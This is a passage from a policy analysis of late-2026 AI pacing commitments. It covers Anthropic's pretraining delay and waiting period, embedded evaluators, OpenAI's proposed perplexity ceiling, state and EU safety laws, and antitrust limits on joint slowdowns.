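In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, who are independent inspectors with roughly an employee's access. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators whether or not anyone else did, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes Altman saying, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier".

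OpenAI's response is one of the clearest cases of one developer's pledge influencing another's. But a company can admit inspectors without giving up its lead, so the response is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a pause.

Evaluators make it harder for a developer to break its other promises unnoticed, though they don't bind it by themselves. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in October Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's findings, published in November, were the source of the estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as before. A company trying to look cautious might have preferred to keep that figure private.

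Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says METR's estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. It also says METR began work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, so the September promise can't fully explain that work. Mowshowitz says neither company has provided full employee-like access, partly because both have valuable trade secrets to protect.

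The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions whether the evaluators are independent. It alleges funding and personal ties between METR and Anthropic's leadership, and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. That contract would give Accenture a reason not to upset Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so it would not have that particular conflict of interest.

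On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, discusses how institutions might change what states do by creating commitments and by serving as costly signals. The accord is weak in both respects. A racer could sign as easily as a reciprocator, and a company that later ignored the terms would risk only bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The accord's main advantage is that six competitors accepted the same terms at once, so none of them had to go first.

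### The terms of Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's November 30 announcements included actions as well as promises. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and safety work by January.

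Some research on the next model continues during the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller experiments were continuing and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. But the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security indefinitely, and it is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those transfers may slow its work on capabilities for longer than the six weeks.

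The 14-day waiting period applies only to models that set a new high in performance, and only to research meant to make the next generation more capable (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security research once it judges the model safe for internal use. It describes the arrangement as a trial.

Suppose a new model speeds up research by 20 percent compared with the previous one, which the company can still use during the wait. The company then loses a fifth of a day's progress for each day it waits. It would lose 2.8 days of progress under Anthropic's 14-day wait, and 12 to 18 days under the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic therefore gives up little by waiting, although the wait does give people two weeks to study a new model before it helps build a successor.

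The pledge is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. Anthropic also decides which projects count as safety research. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge this, but Anthropic hasn't promised to publish a record of how it uses a new model during the 14 days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

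In a prospectus filed on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Lying in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so the delay is probably real. But the company was reporting a past decision, and didn't promise to make the same choice with its next model.

### A delay that investors like

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, and The Straits Times reports a rise of about 8 percent in early trading.

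In the earlier example, a six-week delay lowered a careful developer's payoff by 1 and a racer's by 6, so the racer wouldn't copy it for a gain of 5. Suppose investors reward any developer that delays with a benefit worth 2. The delay then lowers the racer's payoff by only 4, which is less than the gain of 5, so the racer delays too and the delay no longer distinguishes the two types.

But the share price is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little. Investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, so it is unclear why they would have waited until November 30 to reward it. Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, which would force some funds to buy. Amodei also revealed in his essay that Anthropic was using Claude to replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports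 that shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell that day, so investors may have been reacting to the threat to those companies.

The stock was also volatile. It had fallen below $83 the week before, and an 8 percent rise to $98.85 implies it was already back above $91 before the essay appeared. A competitor cares most about how much of Anthropic's lead disappears during the delay, and a single morning's trading can't measure that.

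In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two. People pay *installment costs* over time, and they pay *reducible costs* up front but may recover some of them later. In his experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs could when they were low. Anthropic's staff transfers resemble an installment cost, because the company forgoes capability research for as long as those employees work on safety. Its security work is more like a reducible cost, because a company will recover some of the expense if it goes on protecting its models but will have wasted most of it if it soon abandons the effort.

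Investor approval could also make a developer's restraint last longer, because a company that profits from delaying has little reason to stop. But that approval weakens the signal to rivals, who can't conclude that the company would still delay if investors wanted it to hurry.

### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable such systems become relative to people. According to Republic World, the limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new threshold.

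OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, but the statement includes no numerical limit, timetable or enforcer. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI had taken a similar position in September, when it wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". Without an agreed test of what is safe, a rival could never prove that OpenAI had broken either promise.

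On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better predictions. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone would be or who would verify it.

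Pachocki also published OpenAI's own results. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives these figures for the logarithm of perplexity:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 |

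By publishing these figures, OpenAI gives up a modest advantage it can't recover, because competitors can see how far it has come. It is less certain that publishing them also makes the race safer, since in some of the models described earlier, revealing that a race is close makes it more dangerous.

A limit of 0.70 would be precise but hard to apply to other companies. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, and a model that scores 0.70 on it might score 0.75 on another company's test. Pachocki acknowledges that a model can become more capable by reasoning at length before it answers, without a change in its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build something much more powerful. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal.

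### When a policy becomes a legal duty

Laws can tie a developer's hands more firmly than its own announcements because someone else imposes the penalty. Three laws affect safety policies that developers once wrote voluntarily:

| Law | When it applies | What it requires | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
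| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Large developers must publish and follow a similar framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| The European Union's AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

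SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its published framework or make materially false statements about its compliance. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which makes violations harder to hide. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

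Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* alongside it. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and use another "for real" if they need to. Keeping the two apart is understandable, because a company could be fined for missing an ambitious goal that it put in a binding framework. The law may therefore make companies' minimum promises more durable while encouraging them to leave their most ambitious ones outside it.

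The size of the fine matters too. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a safeguard, and regulators would catch it half the time. A $1 million fine would cost it $500,000 on average, which wouldn't deter it. If the developer had annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest possible European fine would be $1.5 billion, or $750 million on average. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but even a tenth of it would cost the developer $75 million on average, enough to outweigh the gain in this example.

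The European rules come closest to covering the decision to stop. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, a developer agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the severe risks acceptable, but it sets most of the criteria itself. The Act mainly covers models offered in the EU, so its requirements are less clear for a model that a company keeps for its own research. SB 53 covers internal use, but neither it nor the RAISE Act sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop.

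Amodei wants federal legislation to go much further. He would require risk assessments before companies train a new frontier model or use it internally, and he would let authorities block training or release if a model's safeguards fell short. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators and observe the 60-to-90-day waiting period, which regulators could extend. He acknowledges that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Such a law would bind both reciprocators and racers, so a careful developer would no longer have to guess which type its American rivals were.

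Anthropic's private lobbying was less ambitious. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that the company had promoted to Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Two days after the Politico report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws, and in November Amodei argued that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. His essay names no bill or sponsor for the waiting period, so it is too early to say which version the company will fight for.

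### Why rivals can't just sign a contract

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to sign an assurance contract with one another instead of waiting for Congress. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Customers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their losses.

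Good intentions may not be a defense for developers who agree not to race. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that kept its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the Court held that believing competition is harmful can't justify an agreement to avoid it. AI developers who said that racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

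Each company can decide on its own to slow down, and competitors can lobby together for a law that slows them all. The antitrust risk grows when they coordinate their own schedules. A contract with dates and penalties would give each company confidence that the other would comply, but it would also look more like a cartel, so it probably carries more risk than a public promise to match a rival's safety practice.

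Holland & Knight says that existing antitrust exemptions give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce the damages companies owe over joint research, but it wasn't written to let them delay their products together. A president's approval doesn't exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act either, so the White House accord doesn't remove the antitrust risk. The firm suggests involving the government early and possibly asking Congress for a specific exemption. It also warns of other legal risks, including trade secret disputes and shareholder lawsuits.

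### Who gains, and who hasn't joined

Even a legal slowdown could help the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative argues that established developers can bear burdens that would ruin a newcomer. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which protects most small developers. But Tech Trenches replies that a company trying to catch up would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with far less money.

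Tech Trenches also complains that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear close to product launches or fundraising, but admits that it can't prove the timing was deliberate. A commercial motive doesn't make a pledge less reliable, and may make it more durable, as long as restraint stays profitable. The bigger concern is that companies will choose forms of restraint that burden their competitors more than themselves. An independent regulator could reduce that danger by setting the terms, although the companies would still lobby it.

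Unwilling competitors are harder to deal with. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic in June supported a slowdown that would apply only if every rival also slowed down. The blog dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The November delay has no such condition, which makes it a more meaningful sacrifice. It is still a small one, because a competitor that ignores it gains only about six weeks.

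US law can't do much about developers in China. Fudan University describes a proposed pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify one another's compliance. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks American companies can slow down somewhat without losing their lead, especially if export controls keep advanced chips out of China. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even safer than Amodei does. If the lead were eight months, a six-week delay would use up about a sixth of it, so delaying one model would put the lead at much less risk than delaying every new model.

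Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer and country joined. Amodei has said that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he would refuse even a universal pause, Anthropic isn't a reciprocator on that question, and no promise from its rivals would persuade it to stop.
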